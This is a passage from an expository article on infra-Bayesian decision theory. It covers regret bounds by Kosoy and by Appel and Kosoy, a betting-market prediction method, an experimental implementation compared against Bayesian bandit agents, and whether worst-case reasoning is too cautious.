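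The offsets depend on what the agent would have done in the other branches, so the agent needs a plan for situations that never arose. Updateless decision theory, which has an agent choose its whole policy in advance, also requires such a plan. Diffractor presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to implement that theory.

Diffractor also gives the "Nirvana trick", a method for problems with a predictor. The agent considers one environment for each possible prediction and imagines that it would receive infinite reward if it ever acted against that prediction. Because the agent looks only at the worst case, it ignores every environment where the prediction is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. This version of the trick works only for policies that don't randomise.

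### Regret measured against a guarantee

A rule for choosing is not yet a guarantee about learning, because the agent doesn't know at the start which of its hypotheses are true. Kosoy's thesis gives the first regret bounds for this kind of learner. If H is a true hypothesis, regret after N rounds is

N · V* − (expected total reward),

where V* is the value of the best option under H, and the environment is the least favourable one that H allows.

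This benchmark is lower than the one in ordinary bandit problems. Suppose H guarantees a reward of 0.4 for one option, and another option gives a reward of 0.7 every time. A learner that averages 0.4 has no regret against H, but its ordinary regret is 0.3 per round. The lower benchmark allows for a wider range of environments. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a stable number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. There are infinitely many settings, and a small change may make drivers suddenly switch routes, so the usual assumptions about bandits fail. A hypothesis that specifies only the average total number of trips can still be true.

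Kosoy's algorithm combines optimism and pessimism. It keeps the set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats that hypothesis's best option until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set, and then picks again. The agent gets the guaranteed reward if the hypothesis was right, and otherwise learns which hypotheses to rule out.

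Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N,

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with N. Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. R is large if a small error about outcomes can mean a large error about the hypothesis. S is the sine of an angle between the set a hypothesis allows and the boundary of all possible outcomes, and it is small when the two are nearly parallel. The number of options doesn't appear, so it can be infinite. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on R, S and Z in some way. If a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

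These bounds cover hypotheses that fix certain averages exactly, such as the number of trips. Hypotheses that only set a lower limit are harder to learn. In one family of examples, the options are directions in a D-dimensional space, and each hypothesis is nearly equivalent to the claim that one direction gives at least a certain reward. Regret is at least of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)) in these examples. With 101 dimensions this is N^0.98, so the average regret per round hardly falls as N grows.

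### A market for incomplete hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of hypotheses. It measures the difficulty of a problem by a "decision-estimation coefficient". Suppose the agent has a prediction for every action, and some hypothesis agrees closely with that prediction on the actions the agent is about to take. The agent's observations will provide little evidence against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis also implies that the agent could guarantee itself more reward than it is going to get, the agent falls short without learning much. The coefficient is roughly the largest such shortfall when the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimize it.

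Regret over T rounds is then at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus the amount by which the agent's predictions overestimate its rewards. Regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1 if the agent can predict accurately enough and the coefficient shrinks fast enough as its predictions improve. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks too slowly.

The predictions come from a simulated betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Another bettor makes money whenever the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. This means no bettor can keep making money, which limits both kinds of error.

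The second kind needs its own bettor because a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. If the hypothesis promises a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8 and the market predicts 0.9, the hypothesis gives no grounds for betting against the prediction. The BRIA criterion also handles these two faults separately. Its coverage requirement applies to promises the agent ignores, and its ban on overestimation applies to the agent's own estimates.

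With a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error of the first kind is at most about 19, on a scale where the error in a single round is at most 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the market overestimates rewards by at most 470 in total, or an average of 0.047 per round. The first limit grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and the second doesn't depend on that number.

For Kosoy's bandits, the new method reduces the factor Z² to Z. It also covers tasks divided into episodes, in which the agent moves between states and the environment may choose each transition from a set. With h steps per episode, s states, k actions and T episodes, regret is of order √(h²s³kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy measure regret against guaranteed reward partly because, in some of these tasks, regret against the best action in hindsight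 has a lower bound exponential in the length of an episode. Each episode starts afresh, so the bound does not cover traps that last from one episode to the next. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T.

### One recommended action and a lower bound

To prove the bound for episodes, Appel and Kosoy use a very simple class of hypotheses. For each state and step, a hypothesis recommends one action and asserts that

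E[r + f(next state)] ≥ c,

where f is a function that assigns values to states and c is a constant. It says nothing at all about the other actions.

Without f, this is almost exactly a BRIA's hypothesis, which consists of an option to take and a reward of at least c to expect from it. Regret against it is Tc minus the agent's reward, so the comparison doesn't use the rewards of options the agent didn't take. Low regret against every true hypothesis therefore means the same as Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem about guaranteed rewards, except that Appel and Kosoy's version also gives the rate at which the agent's average reward must approach the guarantee.

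They also show that an agent loses nothing by using such simple hypotheses for these tasks, which supports the form that Oesterheld and colleagues chose for their hypotheses. Every hypothesis in the larger class has a simple substitute that is true whenever the original is, and an agent with low regret against the substitute also has low regret against the original. For example, if one option pays between 0.3 and 0.7 on average and another between 0.4 and 0.8, the substitute is "take the second option, and expect at least 0.4".

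BRIAs consider only the present reward. The function f removes this limitation, so a hypothesis can recommend a small catch now because it leaves more fish for the next step.

A BRIA's hypotheses are more flexible in other respects. They can be any efficient programs, so a hypothesis's promise can change every round, and there can be infinitely many of them. Appel and Kosoy's bound depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps. If those numbers are small, the agent can try everything often enough, which avoids the slow learning in Kosoy's example with 101 dimensions.

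The two theories also set different standards for a hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy require its lower bound to hold in every round, whereas a BRIA's hypothesis only needs a good record over its tests. In the bet on remote digits of π, the digits are not random, so the expected reward of a digit is the digit itself, 0 or 1. The hypothesis "take the digit, and expect at least 0.49" is therefore false whenever the digit is 0, and Appel and Kosoy's theory guarantees the agent only the sure amount. A BRIA that can't predict the digits learns to value them at about 0.5.

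### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. The agent stores only the distributions that can be the worst case for some choice, much as a polygon can be described by its corners. In each round, it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list and draws its action from the policy with the best worst-case value. To test the agent, they gave it a single distribution in each of four two-option bandits, and its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

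In one test with two options, the first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second option, because its worst case was 0.4 instead of 0.3. At worst, this loses 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the better option, whereas always taking the first can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of them took the first option. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with an even prior over the allowed range would also have taken the second. The test also involved no learning, so the infra-Bayesian agent would have kept taking the second option even if the first had paid more for a thousand rounds.

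The agent did learn in another test. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better-looking option also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option gave the reward more often, but didn't assign a probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that either took the option with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling.

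| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson, expects 1% risky | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

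The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy agent. Each choice of the worse option in a safe world loses 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose that option 99 times.

These results are little evidence about agents whose hypotheses are all false. The Bayesian agents in the second test had the true world among their hypotheses, and even the wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. The figures are consistent with a chance of catastrophe of about 1% each time the agent takes the dangerous option. If so, an agent that knows which option gives a reward more often should avoid the dangerous one once it thinks the probability that the world is risky is above 4%. The test therefore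 shows an advantage only over Bayesian agents that were very confident the world was safe.

In Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. This is the right threshold, since at 55% accuracy one-boxing (10 × 0.55) and two-boxing (1 + 10 × 0.45) both earn $5.50 on average. But the agent knew the whole structure of the problem in advance, so this did not test learning. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its regret under Knightian uncertainty still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

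### Is the worst case too cautious?

One objection is that people don't choose by imagining the worst. A person may have a stroke in the next minute whatever she does, but it would be odd to plan every minute around that possibility.

Infra-Bayesians can reply that an agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and can still assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Suppose it assigns 95% to an ordinary hypothesis, under which option a gives a reward of 0.7 and option b gives 0.3. It assigns the other 5% to the hypothesis that anything may happen, whose worst case is 0 for both options. Then a is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and b is worth 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The second hypothesis lowers both values by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice.

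The agent in Aryal and colleagues' first test looks stubborn because it had only one hypothesis. Suppose its list had also contained the true hypothesis "take the first option, and expect at least 0.6". A learner with low regret against every hypothesis would then have had to average about 0.6. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner takes advantage of a favorable environment to the extent that some true hypothesis describes the opportunity.

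This reply relies on choosing the hypotheses well, and the theory gives no rule for deciding which uncertainties should have a probability. If the agent in the example had put the ordinary case and the alarming one into a single set, both options would have been worth 0 and it would have had no reason to prefer a. The agent in the test with catastrophes was cautious because its designers did not assign a probability to risky worlds. If they had assigned 1%, it would have behaved like the greedy Bayesian agent that made the same assumption.

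*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes guarantees in general environments as the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism. Those guarantees still require at least one true hypothesis. An agent can always include a hypothesis that allows everything, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing about reward. Hypotheses that support stronger guarantees can be false in more ways. If the second option in Aryal and colleagues' test had sometimes given a reward of 1 with a probability of only 0.2, the agent's guarantee of 0.4 would not have held.
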